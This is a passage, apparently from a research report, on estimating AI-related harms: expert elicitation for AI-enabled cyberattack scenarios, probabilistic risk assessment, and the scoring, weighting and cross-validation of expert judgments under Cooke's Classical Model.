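Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, made those estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios. Murray and colleagues described AI ability through benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and in effect asked what each factor would be if a given task were the hardest the AI could solve. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, and then repeat the exercise after a discussion. The team says the process takes weeks or months. To save some effort, they skipped steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

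The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no such limit. Expected harm depends on these quantities, so the estimates the experts disagreed about most can have a large effect on a ranking.

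Some answers suggest that the task was confusing or tiring. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently overlooking that baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability. A tactic that attackers use several times in one attack was especially awkward to estimate, because experts had to give one probability for all its uses together.

An expert whose best guess is far from the group's average has some reason to give a wide range, but the experts also differed in how consistently they did this. The correlation between a guess's distance from the average and the width of its range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This correlation doesn't measure calibration, since the whole group could be wrong.

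Expected losses were higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in amateur phishing. They fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute these decreases partly to the simulated experts, whose ranges were often narrower than the baseline's and so left out some of the very high values that raise an average. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help set priorities. That seems slightly too strong for comparisons between scenarios, because human experts estimated the effects of AI in only one.

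The ranges describe uncertainty about average harm, so they may miss rare attacks with enormous losses. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately. They also don't claim that the method works for diffuse harms such as bias or labour market disruption, where there may be no attacker and no clear sequence of steps. For those entries, it may be better to ask directly for a total, such as the number of US jobs lost to AI by 2031, and accept a less detailed estimate.

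### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment

Multiplying probabilities along a chain of events comes from probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear power and aerospace. The landmark US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a disaster by combining fault trees, which work backwards from an accident, with event trees, which work forwards from an initial failure. The experts who officially reviewed the study in 1978 were certain that it had understated its uncertainty but couldn't say by how much, according to Slovic and colleagues. So this approach produced ranges that were too narrow even for a reactor, whose parts engineers could examine.

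Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet do this for a modern AI system. Its decision-making is opaque and changes with new training, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered.

Their version therefore starts from a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it has access to, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace paths forwards from these features to possible harms and backwards from harms to the features that would enable them. They write down their assumptions along the way. In the formula that the framework suggests, capability becomes one link in a chain:

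*P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)*

If the three probabilities were 90%, 20% and 5%, their product would be 0.9%. The framework uses broad bands instead of such precise figures, with each step up covering a much higher range of likelihood or severity. The bands avoid implying more precision than sparse data can support, and they make a wide search for hazards more practical, though Murray and colleagues think the search could still produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Broad bands also can't settle close rankings, such as the earlier one that depended on whether a chance was 1% or 0.5%, because both figures could easily fall in the same band.

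### How much detail is worth having?

More detail does not always make an estimate better. Jackson and colleagues report on a 2026 workshop where 22 experts discussed how to model AI risks. Some participants doubted that such poor data justified complex models, and the paper warns that fine detail may give "a false sense of accuracy". Each additional factor is another number to guess, and the factors may depend on each other. Five factors form ten pairs that could be related, and ten factors form 45. Most current models assume their factors are independent.

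That assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose an attack has three steps, and AI has an even chance of turning out to be very good at this kind of work. If it does, each step succeeds 90% of the time; otherwise, each succeeds 10% of the time. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct answer is about 36%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. SaferAI's models avoid some of this error because each probability is conditional on a stated level of AI ability. They still omit some links, such as the likelihood that a higher success rate would attract more attackers.

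The other objection is that any set of scenarios leaves some out, so many current methods may give only a lower bound on the total risk. Jackson and colleagues think lower bounds may be good enough for setting priorities, though not for showing that a system is safe. Whether they are good enough for ranking depends on how much each set leaves out. Suppose the fraud scenarios add up to 8 billion dollars and cover 80% of the real harm, while the cyberattack scenarios add up to 6 billion and cover 30%. Fraud would rank first, even though its true total would be 10 billion and that of cyberattacks 20 billion. Adding a category for "everything else" would help only partly, since the students and mechanics put far too little in theirs.

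To answer both objections, the paper proposes building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. Organisers could estimate fraud losses from scenarios, victim surveys, and experts' direct estimates of the total. If the results are far apart, the assumptions behind the gap are the ones to investigate. If the models give different amounts but all rank cyberattacks above fraud, that is some evidence for the ranking, which may be all a safety team needs. That evidence would be weak if every model relied on the same doubtful figure, such as a guess about how many criminals use AI.

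## How are experts scored and weighted on questions with known answers?

The figures behind a risk ranking often come from experts, so the ranking depends partly on which experts the organisers trust. The best-known method for weighting experts is the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book. It combines the experts' probabilities in a weighted average, called a linear pool. Each expert's weight depends on how well their probabilities match the known answers to seed questions and how far their answers narrow down the possibilities.

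### Statistical accuracy

An expert who gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles divides the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, the expected shares of true answers, from the lowest bin to the highest, are *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

Once the organisers know the answers to *N* seed questions, they count how many fell in each of the expert's bins and divide by *N*. This gives the observed shares, *s*. They then calculate how far *s* is from *p*:

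*D = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]*

*D* is zero when the shares match exactly, and it grows as they move apart. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. Even a perfectly calibrated expert will usually have some mismatch through luck, so the organisers need to know how much mismatch luck could explain. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent, *D* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. There are three because the four shares must add up to one, so any three determine the fourth.

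**Statistical accuracy** is the chance that a draw from this distribution would be at least as large as the expert's *D* (a p-value). A score near zero means that luck alone would rarely produce a mismatch this large.

Suppose expert A answers ten seeds, and the bins contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers. Each outer bin contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05), or 0.069, and each middle bin contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or −0.047. The four contributions add up to 0.044, and multiplying by 20 gives a *D* of 0.89. The chance of a value at least that large is 0.83, which is A's score. Expert B's bins contain 4, 2, 1 and 3, so seven of the ten answers fell outside ranges that should have missed only about one. B's *D* is 21.1, which gives a score of 0.0001.

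Here are those two results with some other possible ones:

| True answers in each bin | *D* | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 (expert A) | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0 | 16.0 | 0.001 |
| 4, 2, 1, 3 (expert B) | 21.1 | 0.0001 |

A's score is the highest possible with ten seed questions, because a perfect match would require half an answer in each outer bin. The expert with ten answers in the third bin never missed a range but scored only 0.001 because every guess was too low.

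The row with 1, 6, 2 and 1 shows a weakness of the method. In Hanea and Nane (2021), *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, it belongs to an expert who gave the same answers as someone with A's result, except for four medians that happened to be exactly right. A true value equal to the expert's median counts as below it, so the four perfect guesses lowered the score from 0.83 to 0.39. Hanea and Nane therefore advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good and putting little emphasis on differences above that level. Of the 322 experts in their data from studies before 2006, 73% scored below 0.05.

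The chi-squared curve is also a rough approximation when there are only ten seeds, and the score ignores where in a bin the answer fell. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) tested four alternatives that use the answer's exact position, on data from 49 studies. The Anderson-Darling test behaved much like the standard score, while another alternative failed to detect important biases. All four require analysts to fill in the expert's distribution between the quantiles, which adds assumptions the expert may not share.

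More seeds make the test stricter. If B had the same shares on 20 seeds, *D* would double to about 42 and the score would fall to a few billionths. So when experts have answered different numbers of seeds, analysts use the smallest number in the formula for everyone.

### Informativeness

An expert whose ten ranges all contain the true answer, with five true answers above the expert's medians and five below, scores 0.55 for accuracy however wide the ranges are. The Classical Model therefore also measures **informativeness**, or how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a flat background distribution.

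For each question, the organisers find the lowest and highest values that any expert gave, including the true answer if the question is a seed. They usually extend this range by 10% at each end. They then spread each expert's probability evenly within each bin and compare the result with a flat distribution over the whole range. If *r* is the share of the range that each bin covers, then:

*Informativeness = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)*

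The expert's score is the average over the questions. If the answer to a question is a percentage, with a range from 0 to 100, an expert who gives quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 has bins that cover 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of the range, and scores 1.15. Quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 would score 0.55, and quantiles of 5, 50 and 95 would score zero because they match the flat distribution.

A wide range can still be informative. Hanea and Nane give the example of an expert with quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 who also scores about 1.15. The range covers 60 points, but the expert sees a 45% chance that the value is between 15 and 17.

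The score also depends on the rest of the panel. One extreme answer widens the range and makes everyone else look more informative, so analysts can't properly compare these scores between panels. If the answers span about four orders of magnitude or more, as estimates of fraud losses might, Hanea and Nane recommend a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale up to a trillion dollars, estimates of one million and one billion would look almost identical.

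### From scores to weights

The combined score is the product of the other two, with a cut-off for poor accuracy:

*Combined score = statistical accuracy × informativeness, or zero if statistical accuracy is below the cut-off*

An expert's weight is their combined score divided by the panel's total. Suppose a panel consists of A, B and a third expert, C, whose bins contain 1, 6, 2 and 1. Their informativeness scores below are about what they would get for ranges 40, 5 and 20 points wide respectively, in the middle of a 100-point scale:

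| Expert | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Combined score | Weight without a cut-off | Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50% | 50% |
| B | 0.0001 | 2.38 | 0.0002 | 0.03% | 0% |
| C | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 50% | 50% |

C's narrower ranges make up for a lower accuracy score, but B's do not. To match A, B would need an informativeness score of about 4,600, and the highest among Hanea and Nane's 322 experts was 3.81. Halving the width of every range adds only about 0.6 to informativeness, while a few more misses can divide statistical accuracy by a thousand. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, calls accuracy a fast function and informativeness a slow one, which he says is necessary for accuracy to dominate.

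Accuracy also varies far more than informativeness in real panels. In a study of whether Asian carp could establish themselves in Lake Erie, 11 experts had accuracy scores from 0.000002 to 0.76, a factor of almost 400,000, according to the *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation*. Their informativeness on the seed questions ranged only from 0.61 to 1.47.

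The weights then go into the linear pool. If A gives a 10% chance that a certain loss will exceed $5 billion and C gives 30%, the pool gives 20%. Empirical tests are needed to determine whether such a pool beats one with equal weights.

These are **global weights**, which stay the same for every question. **Item weights** use each expert's informativeness on the question being weighted instead of their average. If C knew little about the $5 billion question and gave a wide range with an informativeness of 0.3, C's weight would fall to about 21% and the pooled estimate to about 14%. Item weights can be calculated for target questions because informativeness doesn't depend on the true answer. They help only if experts recognise what they don't know and widen their ranges accordingly. Cooke says anecdotal evidence suggests experts get better at this with training.

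### Choosing the cut-off

The theory behind the Classical Model requires a cut-off but doesn't determine its value. Organisers can set it at 0.05 or 0.01. They can also try several cut-offs, score each resulting pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keep the cut-off whose pool has the highest combined score. Cooke notes that this second approach, known as optimisation, typically gives weight to only one or two experts.

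In the carp study, optimisation gave all the weight to the expert with an accuracy score of 0.76. Two others had slightly higher combined scores, but their accuracy scores were 0.62 and 0.53, and a rising cut-off removes people by accuracy alone. Hanea and Nane warn against taking differences of this kind seriously.

They nevertheless defend optimisation, arguing that an expert with no weight has usually contributed knowledge that the remaining experts already supply. Such experts also still help set the range for each question, and the organisers record their reasons. The carp results were fairly robust too, since the pool still performed well when analysts removed the top expert and recalculated it. However, a panel on AI risks would probably contain experts with quite different specialities. Giving one of them all the weight based on ten or fifteen seed questions would be hard to justify,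 so a fixed cut-off seems safer.

### Can experts gain by misreporting?

Experts who know that a formula will set their weights might change their answers to get a better score. A scoring rule is **strictly proper** if people get their best expected score only by stating what they really believe.

Some natural-looking rules fail this test. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the example of paying experts in proportion to the probability they assigned to the actual outcome. Suppose an expert believes an event has a 70% chance, and the rule pays one dollar times the stated probability. An honest answer earns an expected 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 cents. Claiming certainty raises this to 70 cents, so the rule encourages exaggeration.

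The Classical Model's combined score is only asymptotically strictly proper, which means that experts are sure to maximize their expected score by being honest only when there are enough seeds. An expert who exaggerates their confidence should expect too many true answers to fall outside their ranges. *D* then grows with the number of seeds, and the expert's accuracy score eventually drops below the cut-off. An honest expert expects an average accuracy score of about 0.5, however many seeds there are. Cooke's proof assumes that the expert regards the seeds as independent.

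Ten seeds may be too few to discourage experts from reporting ranges that are too narrow. Suppose an expert's real beliefs follow a bell curve and are well calibrated, but the expert reports their 10% and 90% quantiles as the 5% and 95% ones. With ten seeds, this lowers their expected accuracy score only from about 0.44 to 0.36. If it also raises their informativeness from 0.55 to about 0.76, their expected combined score rises by a little over a tenth. With 100 seeds, the same misreporting would usually push the accuracy score below 0.05.

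The incentive also applies only to the seed questions. Experts who wanted a particular risk to rank highly could answer the seeds honestly, earn a large weight, and then exaggerate on the target question. Mixing the two types of question makes this harder, especially if the answers to the seeds are still in the future and the experts can't easily tell them apart from the target questions.

Cooke considered choosing the weights that gave the pool its best combined score, without scoring individual experts. He rejected this method because the weights generally didn't reflect how well each expert had done, and because it would encourage experts to tilt their answers to get the result they wanted.

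### Why not average the quantiles?

A simpler way to combine answers is to average the experts' 5% quantiles, medians and 95% quantiles separately. This needs no assumptions about the rest of each distribution, but, like averaging best guesses, it can produce an answer that nobody believes. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes two experts with 90% ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging their quantiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as the original ranges and overlaps neither.

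If the second expert's range were 1,000 to 1,001, the averaged range would still be only one unit wide. Cooke (2022) explains why in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, using variance, a standard measure of spread. The variance of an equally weighted pool is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means, so disagreement increases it. Averaging quantiles instead gives a variance no larger than the average of the experts' variances, however far apart their estimates are.

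Averaging experts' quantiles often produces ranges that are much too narrow. Cooke found that this method gave a statistical accuracy below 0.05 in 28 of 49 studies, compared with two for the equally weighted pool.

Averaged best guesses can also be badly off in practice. A panel of 48 experts for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of the equally weighted pool was close to 200. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that errors in experts' single-number forecasts appear to include far more extreme values than a bell curve would, and warns that averages of such forecasts may never stabilize, even with more experts.

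There is a serious case for averaging experts' quantiles instead of their probabilities. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that both methods give forecasts with the same mean but that averaged quantiles are always more concentrated, which they argue can make for a better forecast. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, note that linear pools, which average probabilities, can be too spread out. This excess spread is most likely when experts have much the same information and differ through small errors, because their disagreement is then a poor guide to the real uncertainty. But experts on AI risks often disagree because they have different views of how the technology will develop, and a method that hides such disagreement would be a poor choice.

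Cooke accepts that averaging quantiles is reasonable for interpolation. If an expert has given distributions for how far a pollutant spreads sideways after travelling 10 km and 20 km, averaging their quantiles gives a sensible distribution for 15 km. A linear pool of the two could be more spread out than either.

### Scoring yes-or-no questions

Some useful seed questions have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a particular law will pass by June, so experts give a single probability instead of quantiles. The **Brier score** is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The **logarithmic score** is the natural logarithm of the probability the expert gave to the actual outcome. The same forecast scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it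 doesn't, so closer to zero is better.

Both scores are strictly proper. An expert who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a Brier score of 0.21 if they report 70%, but 0.30 if they report 100%.

Organisers can average either score over the seeds to set weights. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes weighted averages of this kind as an objective way to combine predictions. But the weights depend on the rule used to convert the scores. Suppose three experts have average Brier scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25, and the last simply answered 50% every time. Weights proportional to one divided by the score would be 53%, 26% and 21%, so the third expert would have about a fifth of the influence despite contributing no information. Weights proportional to the improvement over 0.25 would be 75%, 25% and zero. Neither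 rule is guaranteed to preserve the experts' incentive to answer honestly.

The Classical Model has a version for yes-or-no questions, which compares stated probabilities with how often the events happened. Hanea and Nane say it needs many more seed questions than the version for quantiles. They also warn against mixing the two types of question in one exercise.

### The dispute over adding up scores

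Cooke objects to judging experts by adding or averaging their scores on separate questions. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance of heads for each of 100 coin tosses. Each toss gets a Brier score of 0.25 whichever way it lands, so the average is the same for 100 heads as for 50 heads and 50 tails, and we can't use it to tell whether the 50% was right. A rival who had spotted a bias in the coin would score better, but there may be no such rival to compare with.

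Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, give a stronger example. Two forecasters each predict rain for 1,000 days. Each gives a 5% chance on 100 days, a 15% chance on another 100, and so on up to 95%. One is perfectly calibrated. For the other, it rains on 1% of the days in every group below 50% and on 99% of the days in every group above. The miscalibrated forecaster gets the better scores:

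| | Calibrated forecaster | Miscalibrated forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Average logarithmic score (closer to zero is better) | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Days when the less likely outcome happened | 250 | 10 |

Nane and Cooke use Brier's original formula, which doubles the Brier scores. These scores combine calibration with resolution, which is how well the forecaster separates rainy days from dry ones. Here, excellent resolution outweighs poor calibration.

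The last row of the table suggests a defence of this, though Nane and Cooke see it as a defect. Someone who took an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain was above 50% would make the wrong choice on 250 days with the calibrated forecaster and on only ten with the other. With a long enough record, a user could also correct the second forecaster's numbers, for instance by reading "45%" as 1%, but no such correction to the calibrated forecaster's numbers would help the user tell wet days from dry ones.

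The objection is stronger when the probability is used in a calculation. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain on a set of days and it rains on only 1% of them, the estimate of expected rain damage for those days will be five times too high. Estimates of expected harm from AI would have the same problem, and there would rarely be enough similar events to correct it.

The same trade-off affects the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to whole distributions. Suppose the true answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An expert who spreads their probability evenly from 0 to 0.7 rules out 30% of those answers, and one who spreads it evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 rules out 60%, yet Nane and Cooke calculate that both have the same expected score. They still think the score is useful because it can be applied to a single answer, while statistical accuracy needs a set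 of answers. That is also the main practical argument for adding up Brier or logarithmic scores, since a panel may have time for only 20 or 30 yes-or-no seed questions, too few to test calibration well.

The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters most for small probabilities. Suppose one expert gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%. If the disaster happens, their Brier scores are 0.98 and almost exactly 1, which barely distinguishes them. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2, which reflects the hundredfold difference between their forecasts. But an expert who had said 0% would have a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no amount of good forecasting on other questions could offset.

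## Does weighting by performance beat equal weighting?

Writing seed questions is worth the trouble only if experts who do well on them also do better on the target questions. In tests on past panels, performance weighting has usually beaten equal weighting, though by less than the first comparisons suggested. Its advantage comes mainly from giving narrower ranges. Those panels covered subjects such as nuclear safety, food poisoning and invasive fish, so applying the results to AI requires some extrapolation.

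### Testing the weights on the same questions

In 2008 Cooke and Louis Goossens published data from 45 panels that had used the Classical Model. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting, but they had scored both pools on the same seed questions that set the weights. Such in-sample tests favour performance weighting. If ten experts are equally good, one will still score best on a given set of seeds by chance. A pool that follows that expert will look better on those seeds without being any better on new questions.

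Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, show how much this matters. They analysed 33 newer panels, from 2006 to 2015. In-sample, performance weighting had the higher combined score (statistical accuracy times informativeness) in all but one, and its score was on average 3.4 times as high. On seeds held back from the weighting, the average ratio was 1.4. (These are geometric means, so doubling the score in one study and halving it in another cancel out.)

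The ideal test would use the target questions themselves, but their answers later became available for only two of the 45 early panels and none of the 33 newer ones (Colson and Cooke, *Expert Elicitation*, 2018). Researchers have therefore relied on cross-validation, in which they set the weights with some of the seed questions and test the pool on the others.

### Removing one seed at a time

Robert Clemen proposed the simplest version in 2008. The analyst removes one seed, sets the weights with the rest, checks how well the pool predicts the missing answer, and repeats this for every seed. Clemen tried it on 14 of the panels, and performance weighting did better in nine. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would still win nine or more panels 21% of the time, so this was weak evidence. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance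 weighting in 28 panels, but no significant difference when they extended the test to 40. Colson and Cooke note that some of Lin and Cheng's in-sample scores differ greatly from the original ones, so software differences may explain part of the conflict.

In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) argues that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weighting, and uses a coin to show why. Expert 1 says the chance of heads is 80%, and expert 2 says 20%. Each expert's weight is proportional to the probability they gave to the tosses so far, a simpler rule than the Classical Model's. Suppose ten tosses give five heads and five tails. Both experts gave that result the same probability, so they get equal weights, and their pooled probability of heads is 50%.

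Now remove one of the tails. The remaining five heads and four tails are four times as likely according to expert 1 as according to expert 2, so expert 1 gets 80% of the weight. The pool's chance of heads becomes:

*0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68*

The performance-weighted pool therefore gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. It gives a missing head 32% too, while equal weighting gives every missing toss 50%. Over ten tosses, equal weighting assigns the results a probability (0.5/0.32)¹⁰, or about 87, times as high, even though the two pools are identical when they have all the data. The test is biased against performance weighting because removing a question shifts weight towards whoever answered it badly.

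The example is less decisive than it looks. Nine tosses can't split evenly, so a pool trained on them always leans one way, and it really would do worse than equal weighting on fresh tosses of a fair coin. Even ten tosses split evenly only about a quarter of the time. The test overstates the problem for this particular set of tosses, but it correctly shows that weights based on so little evidence are unstable.

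Cooke's argument works better for the Classical Model itself, which scores a whole set of answers at once. Removing one seed at a time means scoring a set of predictions from many pools, whose weights can differ widely. In a 23-seed study of atmospheric dispersion for European and US nuclear authorities, one expert's weight ranged from 41% to 100% depending on which seed was removed, and another's ranged from zero to 59%.

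### The larger tests

Holding back several seeds at once reduces this problem. Cooke took the 13 early panels with at least 16 seeds, split each panel's seeds in half, and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

In 2014, Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani tried every possible split of the seeds in 62 studies, which means 1,022 splits for a panel with ten seeds. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 45 of the 62 studies, and its combined score was on average more than twice as high. But some of the 62 were parts of one large panel with the same experts, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Colson and Cooke left out those studies and the ones that overlapped with their own 33, and performance weighting was still ahead in 31 of the remaining 40. They also mention small coding errors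 found after publication, and the 62-study results don't include the corrections.

Many of Eggstaff's splits set the weights with only one or two seeds, which nobody would do in practice. Colson and Cooke preferred to use 80% of the seeds for the weights and 20% for the test. A panel with ten seeds then has 45 possible splits, each with eight seeds for the weights and two for the test. Performance weighting was ahead in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen less than once in a thousand times by luck. The result depends somewhat on the split:

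| Share of seeds used to set weights | Studies with performance weighting ahead (of 33) | Average ratio of combined scores |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 22 | 1.28 |
| 80% | 26 | 1.44 |
| 90% | 25 | 1.53 |

In 2013 Cooke had recommended keeping at least eight seeds, and preferably nine, for the test. For a panel with ten seeds, that leaves one or two to set the weights, and the top row shows that the case for performance weighting would then have been weak. The 80% split is closer to real use, because organisers set their weights with all their seeds, but it is also one of the splits that most favour performance weighting.

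Cooke and colleagues later applied the 80% split to 49 studies, including the earlier 33. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of them, with an average ratio of 1.63. If the earlier results stayed the same, it won all 16 new studies. Luck would produce 42 wins out of 49 about once in five million times, so there is little doubt that performance weighting tends to win on this measure, though it is less clear how much such a win matters.

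### Narrower ranges, slightly lower accuracy

In the 49 studies, equal weighting was more statistically accurate on the held-back seeds, averaging 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weighting. Performance weighting did better overall because its distributions were more informative. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, they were about twice as informative, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide.

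Cooke and colleagues conclude that the method makes pools much more informative without sacrificing accuracy. That seems a little generous. Most of the 33 panels had ten seeds, so the test had only two questions, and two questions can hardly expose an overconfident pool. Suppose one pool is perfectly calibrated and has an informativeness of 0.5. Another is twice as informative, but its 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. Here are their average scores on tests of different lengths (Cooke's simulations give the accuracy scores for five and ten questions, and the same formula gives those for two):

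| Test questions | Accuracy, calibrated pool | Accuracy, overconfident pool | Combined score, calibrated pool | Combined score, overconfident pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The badly overconfident pool wins when the test has two questions but loses when it has ten, because a shorter test reduces the penalty for overconfidence while leaving the reward for narrow ranges intact. This contradicts Colson and Cooke's argument that a short test doesn't distort the comparison because it weakens both pools' accuracy scores equally.

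Real performance-weighted pools are probably not that overconfident. If every test had two questions and the pools' medians were unbiased, an average accuracy of 0.43 would be consistent with 90% ranges that contain the truth about three-quarters of the time. Under the same assumptions, equal weighting's ranges would contain it nearly nine-tenths of the time. Performance weighting also beat equal weighting in 22 of the 33 studies when half the seeds were in the test, so its advantage doesn't come only from very short tests.

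Narrower ranges would help with some AI risks. A regulator deciding how much to spend on AI-enabled fraud learns little from a range of one billion to 100 billion dollars. Narrower ranges look less worthwhile for rare catastrophes, because most of the expected harm may come from extreme outcomes, and a range that is too narrow gives those outcomes too little probability.

### Judging the pools by another measure

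Comparing pools on the combined score favors performance weighting, because the same score is used to set its weights. Comparing their medians is a more neutral test, because the Classical Model doesn't reward experts for medians close to the truth. In Eggstaff's data, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million held-back predictions. This is weaker evidence than 75 million predictions would suggest, because the splits reuse the same few hundred answers many times, but it is encouraging for performance weighting.

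Cooke and colleagues compared the medians of the performance-weighted and equally weighted pools with a plain average of the experts' own medians. The plain average's error was typically 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool. So most of the improvement came from asking experts for distributions and pooling those. Performance weighting reduced the typical error by about another 11%, and even that comparison was in-sample.

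### When performance weighting fails

Among the 33 studies, performance weighting did worst on the San Diego panel of eight experts. In-sample, its combined score was 0.61, against 0.36 for equal weighting. On held-back seed questions, it scored lower than equal weighting at every split, and less than half as high at the 80% split.

Colson and Cooke don't claim to know exactly why, but they point to two oddities. Equal weighting gave the more informative pool, which is unusual. The panel also had no outstanding expert. The person with the highest combined score had a statistical accuracy of only 0.03. The good in-sample results came from a particular mixture of mediocre experts and could easily have been due to luck.

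Across the 33 studies, the statistical accuracy of the best expert was the strongest predictor of performance weighting's success on held-back seeds, with a correlation of 0.5. The number of experts and the number of seeds made no clear difference. In the larger set of 49 studies, performance weighting scored on average 2.1 times as high as equal weighting when the best expert's accuracy was above 0.5, and 1.2 times as high otherwise. Performance weighting appears to work by finding good judges, so it helps little when a panel has none. In about a fifth of the 33 panels, no expert had an accuracy score above 0.05.

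A panel on fistula shows how luck can distort performance weights when none of the experts are good judges. All eight experts did poorly over the full ten seeds. When Cooke set the weights with only one or two seeds, an expert who happened to do well on those could get most of the weight, and performance weighting beat equal weighting in only 21 of 55 trials. With eight seeds, it did beat equal weighting.

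Colson and Cooke suggest running the held-back test within each new study, and using equal weights if performance weighting beats them only in-sample. This is sensible, but the result from a single study is noisy. For a 2018 ice-sheet panel with 20 experts and 16 seeds, Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 ways of choosing 13 seeds to set the weights. Eight experts received some weight in at least one trial, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. Cooke and colleagues accept that such a test supports the general method but can't validate a study's final weights.

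### Are the differences between experts real?

About three-quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 studies failed to reach the usual accuracy score threshold of 0.05. Among the 320 experts in the smaller set, more than half scored below 0.005 and about a third below 0.0001.

This is a strong argument against relying on one untested expert but a weaker one against averaging several, because disagreement among experts widens the pooled uncertainty range and can make the pool much better calibrated than its members. The lowest accuracy score of any equally weighted pool in the 33 studies was 0.04, even though most of the experts in those pools failed the test.

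Performance weighting also requires that differences in performance between experts persist. Wilson and Farrow found equal weighting inferior in the older panels, but they still worried that these differences might be temporary. An expert could get a low score because of tiredness, distraction or an unlucky choice of seed questions.

Cooke and colleagues tested this by scrambling the panels. For each seed separately, they randomly reassigned the real experts' answers among the same number of imaginary experts. In a panel of 15 experts with ten seeds, each imaginary expert gets ten answers that mostly come from different people. Scrambling removes any lasting difference between individuals, but it doesn't change the equally weighted pool, which still contains every answer.

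Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the experts in each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. A panel's average accuracy score is higher when the bad answers belong to a few people, because the others are left with good scores. If the differences between experts were only noise, the real panel's average should be in the top 5% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that noise alone might explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

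The scrambled panels reproduced the very low scores less well than the very high ones. This suggests that seed questions are better for identifying bad judges than for identifying the best one, which is a reason to drop the worst scorers and keep several of the rest.

### Real differences may still be too small to use

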